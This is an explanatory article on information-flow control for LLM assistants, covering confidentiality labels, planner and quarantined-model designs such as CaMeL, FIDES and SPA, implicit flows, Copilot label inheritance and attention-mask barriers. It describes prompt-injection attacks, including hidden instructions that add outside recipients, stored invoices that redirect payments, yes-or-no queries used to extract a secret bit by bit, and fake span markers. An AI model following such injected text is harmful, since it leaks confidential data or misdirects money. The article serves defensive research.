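Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email Lee a summary of the plan. The summary is labelled {Dana, Lee} and Lee is the only recipient, so the email goes out. If she sends it to a mailing list that includes Omar, the software has to treat everyone on the list as a recipient, and the check fails because Omar isn't in the label. The check also fails if a web page has tricked the model into adding an outside address.

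This rule limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection. A hidden sentence could still make the assistant send Lee a false summary of the plan, because Lee is allowed to read everything in the plan. Costa and colleagues add a second rule that actions with consequences must not depend on untrusted text. The firm can apply this rule to only some parts of an action. For example, it can require that the decision to send an email and the recipient's address come from trusted text, but let the message quote a web page.

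A web search releases information just as an email does, though less obviously. If the assistant searches for "Alder offer for Birch 50 euros", the search company receives the secret. The firm has to decide what information each tool may receive.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, runs its checks before tool calls. It doesn't check replies to the user, because its designers assumed that the user is trustworthy and the attacker is elsewhere. They note that a designer can add a check on replies if this assumption doesn't hold. It doesn't hold at the advisory firm, where the main concern is what the assistant tells Omar. The firm should treat the chat window as another recipient and check each reply's label against what the logged-in user is allowed to see.

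### Label creep

The check depends on the message having the right label, which is hard to determine when a language model wrote the message. When a normal program adds two numbers, the result clearly depends on those two numbers. A language model may have used anything in its context to write a sentence, so the software has to label the sentence as if the model had used everything.

Suppose Lee asks about the plan in a new conversation, and the context's label becomes {Dana, Lee}. He then asks about the accounts, and the label becomes {Lee}. When he asks the assistant to email Omar last year's profit, a number from accounts that Omar may read, the software blocks the email because the model wrote it with the plan in its context. The assistant then looks up a share price on the web. This makes the context untrusted, so under the second rule the assistant can no longer send any email.

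This is *label creep*, the tendency of derived data to collect ever stricter labels until almost nothing may be released. Siddiqui and colleagues take the term from a 2003 survey of information-flow research by Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers. The problem is older than language models, but a model makes it much worse because every reply goes back into the context and passes its label to all later ones. Lee could start a new conversation for each request, but he would have to do the dividing himself.

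### A planner that doesn't see the data

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a *planner*, which decides what to do without reading untrusted text, and a *quarantined model*, which reads that text but can't use any tools. The quarantined model returns its results in named *variables*, which the planner can pass on without reading their contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this prevents untrusted data from changing the label of the planner's context, and so leaves the agent freer to act. The same method also keeps secret data from changing the label.

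The next table follows Lee's request to send Dana the date of Alder's bid and Omar Birch's profit.

| Step | Result | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Open the plan | PLAN | Dana, Lee |
| Quarantined model finds the date in PLAN | DATE | Dana, Lee |
| Email DATE to Dana | sent | |
| Open the accounts | ACCOUNTS | Omar, Lee |
| Quarantined model finds the profit in ACCOUNTS | PROFIT | Omar, Lee |
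| Email PROFIT to Omar | sent | |

The planner's context contains the name PROFIT but not its value. Each call to the quarantined model has its own small context, which never contains both files, so the combining rule still applies, but to less information. If the planner uses the wrong variable and attempts to send DATE to Omar, the check stops it.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed this design into CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the original system works. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and returns "allow" or "deny". An instruction hidden in a document can change what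 a variable contains, but it can't reach the planner or add a step to the program.

FIDES, also from 2025, hides less from the planner. It puts a result into a variable only if showing it would make the label of the planner's context stricter. If the firm labels its own feed of public share prices as trusted, the planner can read the feed directly, because doing so leaves the context's label unchanged. The plan goes into a variable because it is confidential, and a web page with share prices goes into one because it is untrusted.

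Sometimes the planner can't continue without information stored in a variable. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same fixed series of steps completes it whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent, but completing every job due today on a to-do list isn't, because the steps depend on what the jobs are. To get the information it needs, the planner can open the variable and accept the stricter label, or send the quarantined model a narrow query.

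For narrow questions, FIDES restricts the form of the answer, for example to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. It enforces this with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that wouldn't fit. FIDES stores the form next to the label, and a policy may treat a yes or no more leniently than free text. An attacker who controls a web page can then influence a decision but can't supply an instruction.

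A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of a secret, but seven of them could be enough to find Alder's offer by halving the range each time, as in the attack on hidden database rows. A firm that uses this exception has to limit both the form of each answer and how much a series of answers reveals in total.

The designs also depend on the code around the models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor language for the plans because features such as exceptions, which make a program jump elsewhere when something goes wrong, make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops of limited length. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that CaMeL's policies can express detailed requirements, but that its guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

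### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to reduce label creep without a second model. They argued that an answer shouldn't carry the labels of secret documents if it would have been much the same without those documents.

Their method starts by running the model on everything and storing its answer $y$. The software then considers a less strict label $L'$ and removes every document that this label doesn't cover, which leaves a smaller context $C_{L'}$. It measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer from what remains. They use perplexity for this, and accept the new label if the perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance $\lambda$:

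$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{L'}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda$$

Here $x$ is the question and $C$ is the full context. The software repeats the test with progressively less strict labels until none passes. It then runs the model again on the smaller context, discards the original answer, and returns the new one with the new label.

The last step prevents the final answer from copying secrets from the removed documents, because the model that writes the answer never receives them. This holds even if the comparison goes wrong or an attacker manipulates it, though a mistake can make the answer worse.

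Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. In one test, each context held 14 short documents about made-up people, each with its own label, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found the right combination for 86 percent of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used takes much less computation, but it succeeded for 2 percent of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent with the 70-billion-parameter one.

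A test with pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted, was closer to real use. The trusted article alone was enough to answer 647 of the 3,465 questions, so a better label was possible for those. The method found the better label in 57 percent of these cases with the smaller model and 39 percent with the larger. In 23 percent of the cases where the smaller model relaxed a label, it dropped one that the correct answer needed. In both tests, the researchers had the method work from the correct answers instead of the model's own, and an assistant in an office wouldn't have those correct answers.

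The paper's abstract reports improvement in more than 85 percent of cases for agents, based on 40 handwritten conversations. A better label was possible in 20 of them. Working from its own answers, the smaller model improved 17 of those 20 labels, and the larger model improved 19. Asking the larger model directly would have improved 16. The method appears to work, but we don't know how often it would succeed with a firm's real documents and a current model. The best tolerance also differed between the tests, so someone would have to tune it.

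The guarantee also has a gap, because even when the final answer doesn't use the secret text, the software has read that text before choosing the label. Suppose Omar asks whether there is any reason not to buy Birch shares. With the plan in its context, the model writes that a bid is coming. It would be very unlikely to write this from the public documents alone, so the software keeps the strict label and Omar gets a refusal. If the plan had been about another company, he would have received an ordinary answer, so he can infer from the refusal that the firm has secret information about Birch.

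The firm can avoid this by basing the label on the recipient instead of the documents. If it already knows the answer is for Omar, it can search only what Omar may read, as Siddiqui and colleagues recommend. Their method is more useful when Lee, who may read everything, has written a note for himself and later wants to know whether he can forward it.

The extra runs also cost money. With two labels the software needs only one comparison, but each document with its own label can double the number of comparisons. An attacker can also add distracting documents that make it impossible to relax the label.

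### What a branch gives away

Suppose Lee tells the assistant, "If Alder is bidding this month, ask Omar to finish his review of Birch by Friday. If not, leave him alone." The assistant reads the plan, finds that the bid is due this month, and emails Omar to ask for the review by Friday. The email contains nothing from the plan, but the assistant sends it only if Alder is bidding this month, so anyone who knows about the instruction learns the secret from the email or its absence. Even if Omar doesn't know about the instruction, he might wonder why the review is suddenly urgent.

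Computer scientists call this an *implicit flow*. The secret affects which steps the program takes, although no step copies it. Denning's one-line program revealed its input in the same way.

Hidden variables don't prevent this, because the planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and send the email or not depending on the answer. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any given series of steps, the publicly visible results are the same whatever the secrets are. The guarantee doesn't cover which series of steps the agent takes, so someone who can see its tool calls may still learn a limited amount about the secrets. Costa and colleagues decided against full non-interference because it would essentially forbid every publicly visible action after any step that might have read a secret. An assistant that had opened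 the plan could not search the web for the rest of the task, even to check the weather.

Girrens and Wang's SPA, from August 2026, can allow more because its planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner uses a small language with six kinds of step. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or repeat for each item in a list. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so software can determine from the text of the plan which values each step depends on.

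SPA then goes through the steps with a *program-counter label*, which records the information that decided whether the current step would run. It starts with the label of the user's request. At a branch it becomes stricter:

$$pc' = pc \sqcup \ell(\text{condition})$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the combining rule, which for sets of readers keeps only the people who are in both. SPA adds the new label to everything inside the branch. Lee's sentence about Friday would otherwise be public, but it is in a branch whose condition came from the plan, so its label is {Dana, Lee}. Omar isn't in that set, so SPA rejects the plan of action. SPA treats loops the same way, because sending one email per item would reveal how many items there are.

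SPA checks both branches of the plan before it runs anything. It rejects the plan without determining which branch the data would select, so the rejection doesn't reveal whether a bid was due. If the software checked only the steps it was about to take, it would block Lee's email only when a bid was due, and anyone who saw the error message would know that one was.

Even so, the interpreter can reveal information by stopping, because it ends the whole task if a tool fails or a value has the wrong form. For example, a plan might first look for a date in Alder's file and then email Omar the office newsletter unconditionally. If the file has no date and the first step fails, the newsletter never goes out. The program-counter label doesn't cover this, because the plan's text contains no branch. This is one of the dangers of exceptions, and SPA's simpler language doesn't entirely remove it. Differences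 in timing can also reveal information, and Costa and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee too.

### Labels that last until the next request

Agents increasingly store results for later use. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. The agent performs every step correctly, and the attack needs no hidden instruction, but the money goes to the attacker.

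SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description for the planner. The planner writes the description before any tool runs, so an outsider's text can't get into it. On Tuesday the planner reads the description of the invoice details and writes a plan that uses the details without seeing them. SPA inserts the value only when the plan runs, and the value keeps its label. If the payment tool requires trusted information, SPA rejects the payment because the invoice is untrusted. A summary by the quarantined model would be just as untrusted, so the attacker can't get around the rule by having the text rewritten.

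The descriptions can reveal confidential information in an office with several users. Omar would learn nearly everything from the description "Date of Alder's bid for Birch", even if he couldn't obtain the date. The firm would have to give each group its own store, or apply Liu's audience rule to the descriptions as well as to the contents.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. Of 949 attacks, 4 succeeded without label checks and none with them. When tasks ran over several requests, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded without the checks and 0.2 percent with them. In that version, the benchmark counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans. The labels made little difference because writing the plan in advance had already stopped almost every attack. Girrens and Wang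 acknowledge that the test hardly covers attacks that are stored and take effect later. FIDES also stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but both systems failed to complete some ordinary tasks.

AgentDojo mainly measures whether an outsider can take control of an agent. It doesn't measure whether Omar can find out about a takeover. The evidence on that comes from the design, in which the check always blocks a forbidden recipient if the labels are right and all outgoing information goes through it.

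### Who may make an exception

Combining labels never makes them less strict, so someone eventually has to declassify some information. The approval must not come from text that an outsider could have written, because an attacker could then include it in a prompt injection. Costa and colleagues discuss the option of enforcing the rule on trusted actions but not the rule on readers. The assistant may then send a secret to someone outside the reader list, but only if nothing untrusted influenced the request. The reasoning behind this approach, known as *robust declassification*, is that the user presumably wanted the release.

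This is reasonable if the user has the right to give the information away, but a list of readers doesn't show who has that right. For example, Dana is allowed to read Alder's plan, but that doesn't mean she is allowed to send it to a newspaper.

The firm can record this in a second label, which lists the people who must approve a release. Siddiqui and colleagues describe labels of this kind. Adding a source can lengthen the list of approvers, while it can shorten the list of readers. If Dana has to approve any release from the plan and Omar any release from the accounts, a memo based on both sources needs approval from both people.

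The two lists conflict here because Dana and Omar would have to approve a memo that neither of them may read. Approving it unseen would protect nobody. The firm could instead make Lee the approver, since he is the only person who may read the whole memo, or add a compliance officer to both lists of readers. It could also split the memo so that Dana approves the part from the plan and Omar approves the part from the accounts, as long as neither part draws on the other file.

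An approval should also cover only one text and one recipient. If Lee allows Omar to see a share price from a mixed memo, the memo keeps its label, and releasing another sentence from it needs a new decision. Otherwise, one approval could release the rest of the memo.

### Label inheritance in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, already uses a simple version of the combining rule. Companies can give their files *sensitivity labels* such as General, Confidential or Highly Confidential. A label can add a footer to a document and encrypt it so that only certain people can open it. The company ranks its labels by priority, and a higher priority usually means stricter protection.

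For some years, Copilot has passed labels on when it drafts from a labelled file in Word. Since the release of 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates also receive the highest label in the data it used, according to Microsoft's release notes as reported in *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) and *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (Collab365, 2026). Julian Kusenberg, a consultant, tested this with invented documents about a company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation labelled Highly Confidential into a Word report, and the report was marked Highly Confidential without his choosing a label. He rightly relies on the label that Word displayed rather than on Copilot's own statement that the report had kept its classification, because a model wrote that statement and could have been wrong. This single demonstration shows that the feature works,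 but not how reliably.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the same rule applies to new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Content drawn from several sources gets the highest-priority label among them. The new file also inherits that label's protection settings, including any encryption. In the chat window, Copilot shows the user the highest-priority label from the data behind its latest response.

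Copilot's rule for inheriting labels is less strict than those in FIDES or SPA. Users can always replace an inherited label, and they can remove it unless the company has made labels compulsory. So the person who wants to share a file can also declassify it. According to a Microsoft training page, Copilot doesn't recognise the labels on Teams meetings and chats. A new document also doesn't inherit a label if the source's author individually chose who could read the source.

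When Copilot can't apply a label, the result depends on how the user creates the content. If the destination is read-only, for example, the training page explains that Copilot doesn't add the content. For a newly generated file, Kusenberg reports that the user gets a notification and should sort out the label before sharing the file. Withholding the content is safe even if the user does nothing, whereas the notification relies on the user to read it and act on it.

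Companies that build their own agents have to choose their own rule. Microsoft warns in its guidance that without explicit requirements, each development team will make its own choice, and two agents could then label summaries of the same two files differently.

The bigger problem for the advisory firm is that a ranking, unlike a lattice, has no combined label that limits a file to people who may read both sources. Suppose one label encrypts files for the Alder team, Dana and Lee, and another for the Birch team, Omar and Lee. One label must have higher priority, say Alder's. When Lee asks Copilot to compare Alder's takeover plan with Birch's accounts, the new file inherits the Alder label. Dana can then open a file containing information from Birch's accounts, which she isn't allowed to read. If the firm reverses the ranking, Omar can read about the takeover instead.

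The correct label would give access only to Lee, but Copilot picks from the labels on the sources, and neither source has that one. The firm could create a label for the combination of Alder and Birch, but Lee would have to remember to apply it by hand. With ten clients, the firm would need 45 labels to cover every pair.

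## Blocking attention between parts of the context

Lee's assistant couldn't email Omar a profit figure that Omar was allowed to read, because nobody could show that the model hadn't also used Alder's plan. In a plain transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another. If an engineer blocks every token outside the plan from attending to it, the firm can prove that the plan's contents had no effect on the answer, even though the plan was in the context.

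Blocking attention to the plan can give the firm proof that an answer didn't draw on it, which instructions and training cannot. The proof holds however capable the model is and whatever an outsider has hidden in a web page, because it depends only on which numbers the software adds together. The firm can also test the barrier by swapping the plan for other text and comparing the model's internal numbers before and after. An answer written behind the barrier doesn't need the plan's label, so Lee could keep both files in one conversation and still send Omar the profit, as long as the barrier also covers any earlier replies that drew on the plan.

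### Setting a score to minus infinity

In the three-item example, an attention mask replaces the secret's score of 1 with minus infinity. The secret then gets no weight, while the task gets 0.73 and the public price gets 0.27, as if the secret weren't there. A very low score wouldn't be enough, since it would still give the secret a tiny weight.

Blocking one link isn't enough either, because the secret can still reach the answer through the public price. Suppose each value is a single number, with 40 for the public price, 50 for the secret, and 0 for the task. The secret comes first in the context, followed by the public price, the task and the answer. The engineer blocks only the link from the answer to the secret.

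In the first layer, the public price attends to the secret with a weight of 0.3, so its value becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43. In the second layer, the public price contributes 0.27 × 43 = 11.6 to the answer. If Alder's offer were 70 instead of 50, the public price would become 49 and its contribution would be 13.2. The answer therefore still depends on the offer through the public price, as well as through the task.

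The engineer therefore has to stop every token outside the secret from drawing on it, in every layer and every attention head:

| Token the model is processing | May draw on, with one link blocked | May draw on, with a full barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | itself | itself |
| Public price | secret, itself | itself |
| Task | secret, public price, itself | public price, itself |
| Answer | public price, task, itself | public price, task, itself |

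With the full barrier, the public price stays at 40 and the answer receives 10.8, whatever Alder plans to offer.

### The proof, layer by layer

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, an October paper from Microsoft Azure, proves that such a barrier works for any marked run of tokens, or *span*. Let $S$ be the positions in the span, and let $h_i^{(\ell)}(s)$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ when the span contains the text $s$. Under the conditions below, the barrier guarantees that

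$$h_i^{(\ell)}(s) = h_i^{(\ell)}(s') \quad \text{for every } i \notin S \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

for any two texts $s$ and $s'$ with the same number of tokens. In other words, replacing the text in the span changes nothing anywhere else in the model.

The proof starts before the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token, so the vectors outside the span can't contain any information from inside it.

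Suppose that after some layer, the vectors outside the span don't depend on the span's text. Part of the next layer processes each position separately, so it can't bring in anything new. Attention does bring in information from other positions, but the barrier gives every token in the span a weight of zero, so the vectors outside the span receive information only from each other. The model also uses the position of each token, but replacing the span with text of the same length doesn't change the positions of the tokens outside it. The vectors outside the span therefore still don't depend on its text after this layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

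The model computes the probabilities for the next word from the final vector at the end of the context, which is outside the span, so they are the same whether Alder plans to offer 50 or 70. The chosen word is also added outside the span, so the same argument applies to the word after it. This meets the definition of non-interference for any two secrets of equal length.

Tokens inside the span can still attend to one another and to earlier text. This is harmless because tokens outside the span can't use the results. It also avoids a technical problem, since a token that couldn't attend to anything would have no values to average.

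### Conditions for the proof

The span's length and position have to stay the same. If the plan grows from one page to ten, everything after it moves, which may change the answer. The length of a text can also reveal something about its contents, so Russinovich recommends padding spans to fixed lengths where this matters.

The software also has to block every route out of the span. Many recent models combine attention with *recurrent* layers, which keep a running summary of the text and update it at each token. An attention mask has no effect on these layers, because later tokens draw only on the summary and not on individual earlier tokens. Russinovich handles them with a two-pass method. The software recomputes the summary without the span's text, and tokens outside the span use this version.

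Finally, the computation has to be deterministic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Serving software often batches several users' requests, and the other requests in a batch can affect that order. The resulting differences may have nothing to do with the secret, but they make it impossible to confirm that two runs match bit for bit.

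One of the larger models, gpt-oss-120B, needed a further change for this reason. It normally saves computation by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. To get identical results, Russinovich had to send each token through all of them.

### Testing the barrier

Russinovich tested ten open models that range from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters and together use seven designs for moving information between positions. Each model went through four tests on the software that would serve it, because a fault in that software could stop the proof from holding in practice.

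All ten models passed three tests of the barrier. The first replaced the text in the marked span with other text of the same length and checked that every number outside the span stayed identical. The second checked that the attention weights from outside the span to inside it added up to exactly zero. The third ran documents without a marked span and checked that the barrier changed nothing.

In the fourth test, Russinovich placed eight facts only inside spans, then asked the model about them. The model recovered all eight without the barrier, but with the barrier it recovered none and answered "unknown".

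The last test is the easiest to understand but gives the weakest evidence, because a model could have access to a fact and not mention it. Comparing internal numbers would detect even an influence too small to change a word. Russinovich also shows that someone can secretly train a model to ignore marked text, but this only approximates the barrier, because the model's outputs still depend slightly on the hidden text.

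### What a model can still work out

A model can correctly guess answers about text it is blocked from attending to. Russinovich asked a small model whether documents mentioned certain things that appeared only in the blocked text. It answered yes 35 percent of the time because it tends to answer yes to such questions. Anyone who measures leaks by counting correct answers has to subtract these guesses.

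The surrounding text can make the blocked content easier to guess. In another experiment, Russinovich planted a security flaw in each of 18 code files and put a barrier around the flawed part. The models still reported a flaw in 28 to 44 percent of the files, compared with 17 percent of files without a planted flaw. They detected that a function was incomplete, or inferred a possible flaw from its name and inputs. Similarly, if a note outside the barrier mentions "the premium in Alder's offer", the assistant can tell Omar that an offer exists, even if it can't tell him the price.

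The barrier also protects only the marked copy of a fact. In one of Russinovich's examples, a news article gave a football stadium's cost, $60 million, both inside and outside the span, and the model answered correctly from the mention outside. If Lee has pasted Alder's price into an unmarked email, a barrier around the plan won't stop the assistant from finding it there.

The model can also tell that a passage is missing, because the markers at either end stay outside the blocked text. If a search for "Birch" adds the plan to the context only because the plan mentions Birch, the presence of a blocked passage depends on what the plan says, and the assistant might tell Omar that the firm has restricted material on the company. Leaving the plan out of the context avoids this.

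### A mask that points the wrong way

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposed an earlier attention mask, *Contextual Integrity Verification*, which ranks text by how far the system trusts its source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by text from the user, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature ties each token to its rank, so an outsider can't pass off a web page as an instruction from the developer. The stated aim is to stop less trusted text from affecting more trusted text.

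The mask in the paper does something else. It sets the score to minus infinity when

$$T(q) < T(k)$$

where $T(q)$ is the rank of the token the model is processing and $T(k)$ is the rank of the token it would draw on. This stops a web page from drawing on the user's request, but lets the user's request draw on a web page that came before it. Gupta's theorem states that the less trusted text can't influence the more trusted text. The proof assumes that the mask blocks exactly the links that the printed formula allows.

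In the paper's example, the developer's instructions rank 100, the user's messages 80 and a web page 20. Each generated word gets the lowest rank of anything before it, so any answer generated after a web page enters the context also ranks 20.

| Link | Mask in the paper | Mask that would fit the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| User's text draws on an earlier web page | allowed | blocked |
| Web page draws on the developer's instructions | blocked | allowed |
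| Answer draws on the user's text | blocked | allowed |
| Answer draws on the web page | allowed | allowed |

Reversing the inequality would repair the theorem, but the answer would still have the same rank as the web page and could draw on it freely. Russinovich also notes that this method lets the model read untrusted text while generating. The inequality as printed would prevent the answer from drawing on the user's question, which would make an assistant almost useless.

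Gupta nevertheless reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against a protected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with about half without protection. The theorem can't explain this result, and the code may differ from the formula in the paper, so the result is best treated as a measurement on those prompts. The protection also increased the response time from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

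The printed mask would make more sense if the ranks stood for secrecy. No token could then draw on a token ranked above it, so if the plan ranked above Omar's answer, it couldn't influence the answer directly or through other tokens. But a single ranking, like Copilot's labels, can't keep Alder's plan and Birch's accounts apart. Gupta also acknowledges that the method doesn't separate sources of the same rank, and both files would rank as documents.

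### Training a model to use origin labels

An infinite mask removes a document completely, which can disrupt a model that wasn't trained with such gaps. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) introduced *Provenance-Aware Transformers*, which use a milder restriction and are trained to work with it.

The software gives each token one of four origins: the developer, the model itself, the user or other trusted sources, and untrusted outside sources. The model adds a learned vector for the origin to each token's own vector, and a learned number to each attention score:

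$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the origin of the token the model is processing, and $r_j$ is the origin of the token it would draw on. $B$ is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of origins. Before the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues put a large negative number in the entries where the model's or the user's tokens would draw on untrusted text. They include the user's tokens because untrusted text could otherwise reach the answer through them.

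Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples, such as conversations and maths problems, so that the model learns to work with the new labels without losing its general abilities. The second uses 60,200 examples, some of which contain a hidden instruction. The correct answer is the same with or without the instruction, so the model learns to ignore it.

The table shows how often hidden instructions took control of Llama 3 8B. The first column covers attacks similar to those in training, while the other two cover unfamiliar ones:

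| Version | Familiar attacks | Text classification | Maths tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same training, no origin labels | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| With origin labels | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With origin labels, attention table switched off | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Training alone stopped most of the attacks, and the origin labels helped mainly with unfamiliar ones. The trained model depends heavily on the attention table. Without the table (last row), it followed hidden instructions more often than the original model did.

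This is strong evidence of a tendency but not a guarantee, because the numbers in $B$ are finite and untrusted text therefore always keeps some attention weight. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks optimised using the model's own weights. These succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2 percent of the time against the protected one. Even a 1 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

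The training examples also make the problem easier than it would be in an office, because they label the hidden instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A real assistant doesn't know which sentence on a web page is the attack, so it would have to label the whole page as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress useful information on the page along with the attack. If the firm labelled its share-price page this way, the assistant would have trouble reporting the share price.

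### Steering the model by permission

*PERMIT* (May 2026) changes the vectors inside the model and leaves attention alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave each of two models the same question and documents under different instructions about what the user may know. They compared the vectors at the last token and found that the instructions shifted them in a regular way. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation in these shifts, although each vector has 3,584 dimensions.

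Permit learns a small set of such directions. While the model writes an answer, the software measures how far its current vector $h$ points along them, adjusts those measurements for the user's permission level, and adds the change back:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{T}\big(\psi(Rh) - Rh\big)$$

$R$ contains the directions, $\psi$ is the learned adjustment for the permission level, and $\alpha$ sets the adjustment's strength. The original model stays unchanged, and the new parts add about 0.002 percent to its parameter count.

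Sun and colleagues tested this on questions about hospital records, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. They counted how many answers revealed something the user wasn't allowed to know:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rule written in the instructions | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Permit | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With Permit, Llama answered permitted questions about as accurately as with the written rule, and Qwen answered them much more accurately. When users tried tricks such as claiming to be an administrator, Llama leaked information in 1 percent of cases with Permit and 14 percent with the written rule. A weak adjustment lets more information out, while a strong one also suppresses permitted information.

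The zero in the table means that no answer in that test disclosed restricted information. The model still had all of it in its context, where attention could draw on it. At the advisory firm, Permit might stop the assistant from mentioning Alder's offer, but the offer could still move the assistant's valuation of Birch towards 50 euros, and this test wouldn't detect that. Sun and colleagues describe Permit as an addition to existing access controls and don't claim formal guarantees for it.

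### Separating what the model has learned

An attention mask can't remove information that the model learned in fine-tuning, because that information is in the model's weights, not in the context. The firm could keep the information separate by training a model for each group of readers, but it would soon need far too many models.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, start with a publicly trained model and leave its weights unchanged. They then train only one small add-on, called an *expert*, for each set of files with the same readers. The firm would train one expert on the plan and another on the accounts. Omar's requests would use the public model and the accounts expert, while Lee's could use both experts.

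This satisfies non-interference for the training data. If someone changes the plan and retrains its expert, the probability of every answer Omar could get stays exactly the same. The guarantee follows from how the parts are combined and doesn't require testing the model's behaviour. It doesn't cover documents that the software adds to the context later.

The software also has to choose between experts without revealing anything about files the user can't read. A large company might have hundreds of experts, so the system picks the few that best fit the request. Many systems train this selection step on all the data together, but then an inaccessible file could affect which experts the system picks. Tiwari and colleagues compare the request only with the sets of files the user may read. When their system groups similar sets to speed up the search, it recalculates the centre of each group for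 each user, leaving out inaccessible files. It also weighs the experts' predictions using only the experts the user may access.

The experiments used GPT-2 and OPT, two older models, with forum posts and code from public repositories. Compared with training on public data alone, the experts improved perplexity by 38 percent on the posts and by 44 to 62 percent on the code. Responses took at most 1.9 percent longer when the experts ran in parallel. These gains may not carry over to current models, which already contain far more knowledge, but the argument for separation doesn't depend on the model's size or age.

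Strict separation also keeps Omar's assistant from learning anything from other teams' files, even harmless things such as how the firm formats a report. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) accepts some influence from those files to keep these general lessons. It divides the restricted files into two groups and trains one model on each. For a particular user, it then takes the model that wasn't trained on that user's files and trains it on those files too. For Omar, both models would be trained on Birch's accounts, but only one would be trained on Alder's plan.

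The software combines the two models' predictions with an average that stays close to the smaller number. Suppose the model that knows the plan considers "50" a hundred times as likely as a typical next word, while the other gives it a score of only 1. An ordinary average would be 50.5, but the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 1}{100 + 1} \approx 2$$

so the secret hardly stands out. Words that both models consider likely keep their high scores.

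Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much the combined model can expose. Let $r(t)$ be the score of a word $t$ in the combined model and $r_i(t)$ its score in either of the two original models. With the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{r(t)}{r_i(t)} \le 2\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the factor by which the two models' scores typically differ. If that factor is 1.21, no word can score more than 2.2 times as high as it does in the model that doesn't know the secret.

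This guarantee is weaker than non-interference, because the plan may still have a limited effect on Omar's answer. It also protects a secret only if one of the two models never learned it. If the offer price appears in both groups of files, both models will give it a high probability, and so will the combination. Segal and colleagues therefore say that files that share a secret must go in the same group. A firm whose projects overlap heavily might be unable to divide its files this way.

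### What a firm needs to use a barrier

The most obvious drawback of blocking the plan is that the assistant can't use it. If Omar asks whether he may buy Birch shares, the assistant would answer as if there were no takeover and might tell him to go ahead. Lee also couldn't use the assistant to check whether the firm can advise both clients, because that requires both files. Blocking attention only between the plan and the accounts wouldn't keep them separate, because the assistant could still combine them in its answer.

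Russinovich acknowledges that deleting the plan before the model reads the context is easier, if the firm can do that. The barrier is more useful when a document has to stay in one piece. For example, one paragraph of a long memo of Lee's might mention Alder's offer, and the assistant may need to use that paragraph for Dana but not for Omar. Russinovich suggests that law and finance firms could use barriers to separate their clients' matters in a shared assistant, but hasn't tested this in a firm.

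Blocked information can leak through stored results. To save time, the serving software usually keeps the keys and values of text it has already processed and reuses them for later requests. Suppose the assistant first processes the memo for Lee, with the paragraph about Alder's offer visible. The keys and values stored for later paragraphs may then contain traces of the offer. If the software reuses them for Omar and blocks only the offer paragraph, those traces can still affect the answer he gets. The software has to keep separate stores for people with different permissions, or process the memo again for Omar.

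The markers around a span must also be unambiguous. If they are ordinary text, an outsider could write an end marker partway through a web page, and the rest of the page would fall outside the barrier. The software can prevent this by neutralising any markers it finds in the text or by choosing random ones for each request.

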